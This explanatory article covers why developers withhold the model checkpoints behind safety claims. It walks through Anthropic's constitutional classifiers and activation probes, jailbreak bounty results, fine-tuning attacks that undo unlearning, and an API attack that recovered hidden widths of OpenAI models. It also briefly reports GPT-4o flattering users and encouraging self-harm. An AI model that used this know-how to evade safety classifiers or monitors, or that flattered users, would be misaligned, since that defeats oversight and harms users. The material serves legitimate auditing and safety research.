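# Why AI developers do not release the model checkpoints behind their safety results

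## What a safety checkpoint is and what its release requires

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that produces text, and weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that hold what the model has learned. Training changes the weights gradually, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. When a developer applies a safety technique to a model and publishes a result, for instance that the model now refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, the safety checkpoint is the copy that was tested to get that result.

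Outsiders seldom get the checkpoint behind a safety result. Many of the best-known commercial models are closed, which means that people can query them through a chat window or a programming interface (an API) but cannot download the weights. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models. Readers who want to check a safety result for a closed model have to rely largely on the company that reported it.

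### How developers build a model, and where safety work enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of making a model. Developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights when it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model, which takes far less computing. They show it examples of good answers, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, until the text predictor becomes an assistant that follows instructions. Finally, they build a product around it, with a chat interface, web search and filters. The model that serves customers is called the production model.

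Strictly, a base model is the model that pretraining produces. Safety researchers often use the term more loosely for whatever model they apply a technique to, which may already follow instructions. The looser sense is the relevant one for judging a technique, because the fair comparison is with the model just before the technique was applied.

Developers can do safety work at any stage of building a model. The earliest is data filtering, where the developer removes certain material, such as virology papers, before pretraining starts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model.

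Robustness training is part of fine-tuning. Robustness is how well a model's safe behaviour holds up when someone tries to break it with prompts or further training. Developers improve it mainly by creating their own attacks and training the model to handle them. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a forbidden request past the model's refusals, for example by writing it in Morse code or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

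Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or data from a model, and it too usually happens after pretraining. Such removals have proved brittle, and some researchers now make them earlier. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining and found that the resulting models were substantially harder to retrain on medicine than models that had filtered data or later unlearning.

External filters do not change the main model's weights. A filter is separate software, often itself a trained model, that screens the user's request or the draft answer and blocks what looks dangerous. A robustness figure measured with a filter describes the model and filter together, which complicates the question of what to release. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters of this kind, and their robustness result is tied to a closed model. Publishing a filter beside the weights would let researchers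 study it but would protect very little because, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

### What weights allow that queries do not

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Most current third-party evaluations work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Testing with prompts can show that a model is unsafe, but it gives much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because nobody can try every prompt, and an untried prompt could produce a worse reply than any found so far.

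With the weights, an outsider can train the model a little further and see whether knowledge that was meant to be removed comes back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then attacked the resulting models both with prompts and with changes to the models' internals. Under the method that scored best, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 70 per cent to 26, about the level of random guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28 per cent, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66. A tester who could only query the model would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. One other method kept accuracy to 36 per cent or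 less under every attack, but its model could barely write fluently. Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning, a very small amount of training, can undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

Weights also let an outsider inspect activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between prompt and reply. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain that this matters for claims that a model lacks a trait, because a model that hides the trait during testing gives the same replies as one that never had it, though its activations may differ. They cite an experiment in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But they do not think such methods are mature enough to settle these claims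 on their own.

A released checkpoint also gives researchers a copy that stays the same. A company can change or withdraw the model behind an API at any time. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues count being able to withdraw a model as an advantage of closed models, and in this case it did benefit users. But a researcher who had measured something on the withdrawn version could no longer repeat the measurement.

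Developers can also give partial access without releasing a checkpoint. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. A developer can also let chosen auditors work with activations while the weights stay on its servers, or invite them to its offices. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes both of these arrangements for auditors. Both require the developer's consent, and everyone who isn't invited still has to trust what the auditors report.

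### The files behind a claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give an example of a robustness claim: training on a written set of principles makes a model refuse 99 per cent of jailbreak variants. To check it, an outsider needs the checkpoint, the jailbreak prompts, the text of the principles, the rubric for what counts as a refusal, and any filter that was running during the test. To find out how much the training raised the refusal rate, the outsider also needs the checkpoint from just before the training.

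For an unlearning claim, such as "this model no longer holds hazardous biology knowledge", that earlier checkpoint is indispensable, because the score itself compares the two. Che and colleagues compute it like this:

*unlearning score = (fall in accuracy on the removed subject − fall in general ability) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy of random guessing)*

A score of 1 means the subject was completely removed with no loss of other abilities, and the original model scores 0. Che and colleagues' best method lowered accuracy on the removed subject by 44 points out of a possible 45, and general ability by about 1 point, which gives a score of 0.96. Calculating this score requires the checkpoints from before and after the procedure. Anyone checking the result also needs the training texts (in this experiment, 1,600 biology passages to forget and up to 1,600 general ones to retain), the test questions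 and the settings of the fine-tuning attack. Che and colleagues published 64 of their checkpoints, so other researchers can attack the same models.

The wording of the claim matters as much as the files. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an unlearning method, K-FADE, without claiming that it resists fine-tuning, and the paper's tests confirm that it does not resist full fine-tuning. That is reasonable for a closed model that outsiders cannot retrain. A developer could therefore truthfully report successful unlearning on such a model and still expect fine-tuning to undo it once the weights were public.

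Weights alone are not enough to check every safety claim. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list the checking of developers' claims among the benefits of open weights, but they concede that nobody can reproduce the training without the data and the code. Even open releases rarely include these. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the full recipe for its training data. The missing data and code hardly matter for attacking a finished checkpoint, but they matter a great deal for finding out whether, say, data filtering made the model safer.

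### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about themselves and their flagship models. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall is probably due to stricter scoring and to changes in the indicators, 55 of which were new. Some companies that release their models' weights also scored low. Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26.

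Eight of the 13 companies say which safety mitigations they apply in post-training. Three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish evaluations of how well those mitigations work. None publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation, even by a standard that required only code and prompts, not weights. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) release the weights of their flagship model. IBM is the only company that both releases its flagship's weights and publishes an evaluation of its mitigations.

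Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford approach the gap by sorting claims into five types. For each type, they list what a checker would need and what is typically missing.

| Type of claim | Needed to check it | Typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test: the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
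| Alignment gain: training cuts toxic output by 80% against the base model | Training configuration, reward model (which scores answers during training), evaluation pipeline, base checkpoint | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary: hired attackers found no added weapons capability above a threshold | Protocol, the threshold and its rationale, scope of the tests | Protocol and rationale |
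| Controllability: the model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak set, written principles, rubric, checkpoint | Jailbreak set and rubric |
| Risk summary: the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, independent access |

They call the pattern an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, the more consequential a result is, the more firmly researchers expect to be able to rerun it. An image-recognition result comes with code, weights and a fixed test set, but a company's conclusion that its model poses no systemic risk often comes with no traceable method, even though governments may act on it. Their most telling example is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a second British group evaluated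 the model independently. But key sections stayed redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

The table records the judgement of four researchers who are arguing for a position, not a count of published claims, though the Index figures point the same way. A checkpoint appears in only two of the five rows, so releasing weights would not settle everything. Most of the missing items are prompts, rubrics and protocols. Some prompts are dangerous to publish, but a company could release many of these items without giving away any part of its model.

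### The developer's options and the four barriers

A developer with a safety checkpoint on its servers can do one of five things:

- Release the production checkpoint, so that outsiders test the very model the claim describes.
- Release one component, such as a filter, and keep the rest.
- Repeat the work on an existing open-weight model and release the result, which is then a derivative, a model made by modifying another model's weights.
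- Train a new model for release. OpenAI took this course with gpt-oss, a separate model that it built for release.
- Release nothing, and publish a description of the work, perhaps with private access for a few auditors.

Repeating an experiment or building a model for the purpose produces a substitute for the unreleased original. Tests can show that a technique works on the substitute, but concluding that it also works on the original requires a further argument, and the strength of that argument varies a lot from case to case.

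Four barriers help explain why companies with closed models rarely release the production checkpoint. One is that release could expose trade secrets, because the base model embodies design choices and training methods that competitors want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect such secrets.

Releasing a checkpoint can also expose training data. Models store some of their training text in their weights and can reproduce it nearly word for word. Outsiders can sometimes recover this text, which is called extraction. Wan and colleagues cite copyright suits against developers as a reason developers are secretive about their data.

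Licences make it harder to release substitute checkpoints. A developer that repeats its work on someone else's model must follow the original licence terms, and the terms for Meta's Llama models, a common choice, are restrictive.

The last barrier is the cost of preparing a separate model. IBM put the total cost of Granite 3 8B, a small model by current standards, at $10 million, including $4 million for processing the data and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

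Hazardous knowledge left in a model is a separate reason to withhold its weights. After release, anyone can fine-tune them for harmful use, and nobody can recall them.

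## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a robustness result tied to a closed model

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It published a version of its screening system, Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025, and in January 2026 it published a successor that needs much less compute. Hundreds of outsiders have attacked the system by sending it prompts, some for large cash prizes. But Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude or of the classifiers, so the public cannot test the system's parts separately to see which one stops an attack.

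The most important parts of this filter are either built from a Claude model or cannot run without one, so it would be hard for Anthropic to publish the filter while keeping its main model private.

### The system of February 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. These jailbreaks worried the researchers most because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help at many steps and could not tell good advice from bad.

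The process starts with a constitution, a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow. The published example deals with chemical weapons. It lists acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals as harmful, and lists as harmless everyday subjects such as common medicines, cooking chemistry and school experiments.

A helpful-only model, trained to answer without refusing, then writes prompts and replies for each category. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites them as known kinds of jailbreak, and adds harmless queries from contractors. When Sharma and colleagues left out the harmless examples generated from the constitution, the classifiers became much less robust, probably because they could no longer identify the limits of the forbidden subject.

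Anthropic used these synthetic data to train two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it and, after each token (a word or piece of a word), estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

Anthropic first tested a strict prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. By Anthropic's estimate, about 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the jailbreaks they reported produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model's. However, the prototype blocked about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a product.

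A second version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7 per cent. Against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The paper therefore reports long human testing of the first version, which was too strict to sell, and automated testing of the more practical second version. In a public demonstration that followed, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the system in a week, and one entry was a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

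### The successor of January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes to the design.

Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads Claude's reply together with the prompt. Some replies that look harmless alone are plainly harmful when read with the prompt. This change made the system harder to break, but it needed 50 per cent more compute than the older design because a larger model had to read every reply.

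Anthropic then added a first stage that uses little compute. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because a flag only triggers a second check and does not block the user. About 10 per cent of traffic reached the second stage.

The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations Claude computes as it processes text, multiplies each by a fixed number, and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Two training details made a large difference. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not get a whole conversation flagged. They also weighted the training toward the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe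 did not learn to flag the harmless opening of a conversation that turned dangerous later.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5 per cent to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision on an escalated exchange blends the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe and 45 per cent on the classifier. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the blend does better than either alone.

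| System | What the classifiers came from | Model guarded | Relative computing cost | Serious breaks found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
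| Two-stage classifier | An internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. A serious break is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an undefended model. No attack answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

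The saving in compute is large and hard to doubt. The gain in robustness over the two-stage system is much less certain, because it is based on a single break. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about two breaks, and at the oldest system's rate about four. Finding one where two were expected could easily be luck. The later rounds of testing also used a different reward scheme and four new questions out of eight.

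The reported drop in refusals also calls for caution, because its size depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent. But its own later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts' success suggests that a clean result from a bounty programme partly reflects who took part and how long they had.

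### What an outsider would need to repeat the test

Customers can test Claude only together with its classifiers. They cannot switch the classifiers off to see what Claude would have done alone.

Anthropic compared attack success rates with and without its classifiers, using a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a helpful-only model and about 14 per cent against the ordinary, safety-trained Claude. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the protection on these prompts therefore came from the classifiers. Outsiders cannot run this comparison themselves, so they have to take the result on trust.

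Another difficulty is that an attack counts as successful only if the answer has at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, so testers need such a model for comparison. A helpful-only Claude would be among the least safe models Anthropic could release. Anthropic could share the marking schemes instead, but these list the key facts that a harmful answer would contain. It could more realistically share them with trusted testers. Anthropic does use such testers, and thanks the UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the 2026 system.

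### Which parts could stand alone

Anthropic could publish the classifiers' full constitution, a few pages of text that anyone could read or use to train a different model. This would show what content Anthropic allows and prohibits, which might help an attacker a little, but it would reveal nothing about Claude's weights. Anthropic has already released a separate document, *Claude's Constitution*, for anyone to use for any purpose. It describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

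Anthropic could also release the synthetic training data without the model, since they are text too. They are far more dangerous, because a model without safeguards wrote the harmful replies in them. A cleaned version, with only the harmless examples and the prompts, would be safer to share but much less useful for training a classifier that reads replies.

Each external classifier, by contrast, is a complete language model. Sharma and colleagues trained the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers guarded. For the practical version, they started from Claude 3.5 Haiku after pretraining but before any training to be helpful or harmless. This worked better than the other starting points they tried, apparently because safety training had taught the finished model a broader definition of harm than the classifiers were meant to apply.

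Releasing that classifier would therefore mean releasing something very close to an early Haiku checkpoint that never had safety training. Someone could fine-tune it to write text again, so a company that hesitates to publish its production model has even more reason to hesitate over this one.

Anthropic could try to avoid this by publishing only what fine-tuning changed. The weights of the classifier are a simple sum:

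*new weights = base weights + change*

Suppose fine-tuning raises one of the base model's weights from 0.80 to 0.85. The published change would be +0.05, and nobody could work out the 0.85 without the 0.80. The same is true of billions of weights, so a person who has the changes but not the base model cannot run the classifier to test it. The changes would still reveal some of the model's design, because they show the dimensions of the layers they apply to.

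The probe is much smaller, and it depends on the base model even more directly. Its calculation is:

*probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations that Claude produces at a given token, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a single number, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Anthropic could publish *w* and *b* in one small file, but only Claude can produce *a*.

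A simplified example with two activations shows why another model cannot replace Claude. Suppose *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −4. If Claude's activations for a sentence are (3, 1), the score is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, and the probability of harm is 73 per cent. If another model represents the same sentence as (1, 3), the score is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5, and the probability is below 1 per cent. The second model may understand the sentence just as well, but each model develops its own internal code in training, so the 500th activation in one has no particular relation to the 500th in another. In practice, the two models would probably also have different numbers of activations.

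The final system's probe was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The best version of the probe used activations from every layer. Anthropic would need to train a new probe for each model it guards, and an outsider would need that model's weights, or at least its activations, to check the probe.

A newer Anthropic safeguard is tied even more closely to a closed model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates each conversation for harm right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with false alarms on 1 per cent. The safeguard consists of the production model and a short instruction, so there is no separate filter to release.

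### What Anthropic published and withheld

| Part | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The chemical-weapons example, harmful and harmless halves | The wider constitution behind the main robustness results |
| Training data | The method of generating them, with practical tips | The data |
| External classifiers | The models they came from, the training objective, the text of the 2025 prompt classifier's instructions | The weights |
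| Probe | The formula, the smoothing window, the training objective | The learned numbers and Claude's activations |
| Decision rule | The 55/45 blend and the share of traffic escalated | The thresholds |
| Attack tests of 2026 | Hours, number of attempts, definition of success | The eight questions, their marking schemes and the collected attacks |

This is much more than most companies disclose about a safeguard, and Sharma and colleagues included the practical tips to help others reproduce the work. The one brief reason they give for omitting other details is "to preserve system security".

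A second reason, commercial secrecy, appears in an earlier study of probes, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to show how little computation a probe needs, which depends on the size and shape of the model it is used with. They wrote that they could not report those details "for commercial reasons", and gave illustrative figures instead. The 2026 paper avoids the same problem by working out an example on Google's open-weight Gemma models. Secrecy about the base model therefore limits what readers can check in a safety paper, even if they never ask for the weights.

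The security reason is the better supported of the two. Anthropic explained that its 2025 demonstration was easier to break than a real product because attackers got feedback from an automatic grader and the classifiers stayed fixed all week. On a live service, the company can watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers in response. Releasing the weights would permanently give attackers the conditions of the demonstration, with fixed classifiers, instant feedback and no monitoring.

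That argument is weaker for classifiers that Anthropic no longer uses. It still applies to some extent, because the later classifiers were trained on data made in much the same way, and an attack on an old one might well work on them too. The commercial reason also applies to old classifiers, since each is still a whole Claude model. But Anthropic has given no estimate of what competitors would gain from a model as old and small as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they seem unlikely to gain much.

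### Rebuilding the method on open-weight models

Researchers without access to Anthropic's weights can still apply the published method to an open-weight model and release everything.

Part of this has already happened. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, presents two prompt classifiers that follow the constitutional method. They are built on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, and anyone can download them. The constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. On seven public tests, the smaller classifier, which has 0.8 billion weights, missed 9.5 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. It scored higher overall than open classifiers up to 30 times its size.

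HaloGuard's results are evidence that a written constitution and synthetic data can produce a good classifier outside Anthropic, at modest cost. They do not bear on most of the 2026 results, because HaloGuard reads only prompts and has no exchange classifier or probe. The two systems' error rates also cannot be compared, because HaloGuard was tested on fixed sets of prompts covering many kinds of harm, whereas Anthropic paid people to keep trying new attacks on one narrow subject.

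A research group could rebuild more of the system by guarding an open-weight model with a probe and an exchange classifier, then paying people to attack it. The testing would probably cost more than the training, but the cost would not be prohibitive. The bounties and survey payments in Anthropic's first programme came to $95,000.

How much such a rebuild could show about Claude depends on the component. The case for applying its results to Claude is fairly strong for external classifiers. Anthropic's own comparison in the table above covers systems that guarded three different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues defend this by arguing that robustness depends mainly on the classifier and much less on the model behind it. If that is right, a result for an external classifier should carry over to other guarded models. However, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of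 five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust, so a small open rebuild would probably understate how robust Anthropic's version is.

Rebuilding the probe on an open model is a weak substitute for testing it on Claude, because the probe reads only the activations of the model it guards. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's internal activations than its final output. A rebuild could test whether that is true of Qwen or Llama, but not whether Claude's activations separate harmful from harmless conversations equally well or have their own blind spots. The earlier probe study warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The 2026 bounty programme tested this on Claude using only prompts.

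A rebuild also could not verify the 0.05 per cent refusal rate, which depends on what Claude's customers ask. It would also miss faults in how Anthropic runs the system. In the first bounty programme, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier had flagged the text, and this briefly looked like a universal jailbreak. A much larger gap came to light in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even the original weights would not have revealed this, because finding it takes an auditor with access to the logs.

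### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's work on detecting misuse also depends on a closed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes came close to the accuracy of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used the findings when it put probes into its public Gemini products. Outsiders cannot run these probes without Gemini's weights. The training data would be awkward to release too, because they include samples of user traffic, although Google removed personal details.

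The researchers repeated part of the work on Gemma-2 9B, an open-weight Google model, using 12 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news topics. None concerns cyberattacks. One of the best designs on these datasets was a standard attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily. On Gemini, the same design did well on short prompts but missed 88 per cent of the harmful requests placed in very long ones, unless its training had included long prompts. The public datasets did not test the change from short to long prompts, so someone choosing a probe from the Gemma results alone could reasonably have picked the design that failed on Gemini's long prompts.

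## Recovering a hidden layer of OpenAI's models: what weights reveal about design

Anthropic's researchers declined to report the size and shape of a Claude model "for commercial reasons", and most companies with closed models keep such figures secret. One of these figures is the model's width, the length of the list of activations it passes from layer to layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of five OpenAI models by querying them through the public API. For the older models this cost a dollar or two each. OpenAI let them publish some of the widths and asked them to withhold others, so the study is a rare record of what a developer treats as secret.

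### How output scores give away the width

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it computes a hidden vector, a list of activations that represents the text so far. Its last layer turns this vector into scores, one for every token in the vocabulary:

*scores = W × hidden vector*

W is a fixed table of weights, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden vector. To score a token, the model multiplies the token's row by the hidden vector item by item and adds up the results. A higher score makes the token more likely.

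The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. Meta's first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. Such a model computes 32,000 scores from at most 8,192 numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how this gives the width away:

| Token | Row of W | Score when the hidden vector is (3, 1) | Score when it is (1, 2) | Score when it is (5, 0) |
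|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the three columns of scores can work out the model's width. For every token, the third score is twice the first minus the second. For "bird", that gives 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. Any further prompt would also produce a column that is a mixture of the first two. Only two columns are independent, so the width is two. If the model were three wide, the third column would almost certainly not be a mixture of the first two.

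With a real model, the outsider needs slightly more columns than the model's width, which means thousands. Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each additional independent direction contributes to the scores. The contributions drop suddenly to almost nothing once the number of directions exceeds the model's true width.

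"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" first tested its method for estimating a model's width on six open-weight models whose widths are public. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of the documented 768, because the model turned out to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

An outsider can also recover W itself from the same scores, but only up to changes that matching changes in the hidden vectors would cancel out. For example, if every weight in W were twice as large and every number in the hidden vectors half as large, the scores would be exactly the same. Many other combined changes would also leave the scores unchanged.

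The method does not recover the rest of the model. Earlier layers are nonlinear, so their outputs are not simple weighted sums of their inputs, and the reasoning about mixtures no longer applies. The researchers' web summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could be extended to steal a whole model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the shape traced by the scores can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one.

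### What OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for the attack, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. They published three of them because OpenAI had since retired those models and disclosure could do no harm. They withheld the two GPT-3.5-turbo widths at OpenAI's request. They recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

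It is not obvious what a competitor would have done with the missing numbers. Width helps in guessing a model's total size, but only together with the number of layers. A common rule of thumb for standard designs is:

*number of weights ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²*

The largest of the first Llama models had 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which gives about 64 billion weights, close to the 65 billion in its name. A competitor who knew only a model's width would have to guess the number of layers to estimate its size this way. This method also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

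The last layer is a small part of a large model. In that Llama model it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them of the attack in December 2023. The attack relied on users being able to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and to raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Google made its changes after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of these two features in the same query. The attack remained possible but became much more expensive, because it costs about ten times as much without combining the features. Anthropic had never let users adjust scores, so this attack did not work on its models.

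These changes also affected legitimate users. Researchers had been adjusting scores to control what a model writes and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning, and the changes made this harder for anyone who also needed to see probabilities at the same time. The companies reduced what outsiders without the weights could learn about closed models in order to protect one design figure and one layer.

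### What a full checkpoint would disclose

Anyone who downloaded a production checkpoint could read its width at once. To run the model, they would also need, and therefore get:

- the number of layers and the size of each one
- the design of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, and the way the model keeps track of word order
- in a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts, how many of them process each token, and the weights that choose between them
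- the vocabulary
- the numerical precision of the weights
- the weights themselves.

Competitors could learn something about the company's costs from the design details. When Elon Musk's xAI released its Grok-1 model, it disclosed that the model had 314 billion weights and used a quarter of them for each token. From figures like these, a competitor can estimate the computing cost of each reply and compare it with the price customers pay.

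The weights are worth far more than the design, because they are the product. A competitor could run the model for its own customers, fine-tune it, or use it for distillation, which means training another model, the student, on what the first one produces. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI, describes how much access matters for distillation. A company that distils its own model can train the student on the original's activations and its full list of probabilities for each token, while unauthorised copiers often have only the text of the replies. A public checkpoint would give copiers the same access to the model as the company, which would have no account to ban.

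Even so, a checkpoint does not contain the training code, the reward models or a record of failed experiments, and it does not show how the developer selected and mixed its data. A competitor with the weights would have a working model but not the full instructions for making the next one.

### When the law protects a secret

The main trade secret statutes in the United States and the European Union both date from 2016 and define a trade secret in similar ways. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Under EU Directive 2016/943, information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, if it has commercial value because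 it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of a current closed model easily pass both tests. The developer spent a great deal to produce them, competitors would pay for them, and only the developer's staff and systems can read them.

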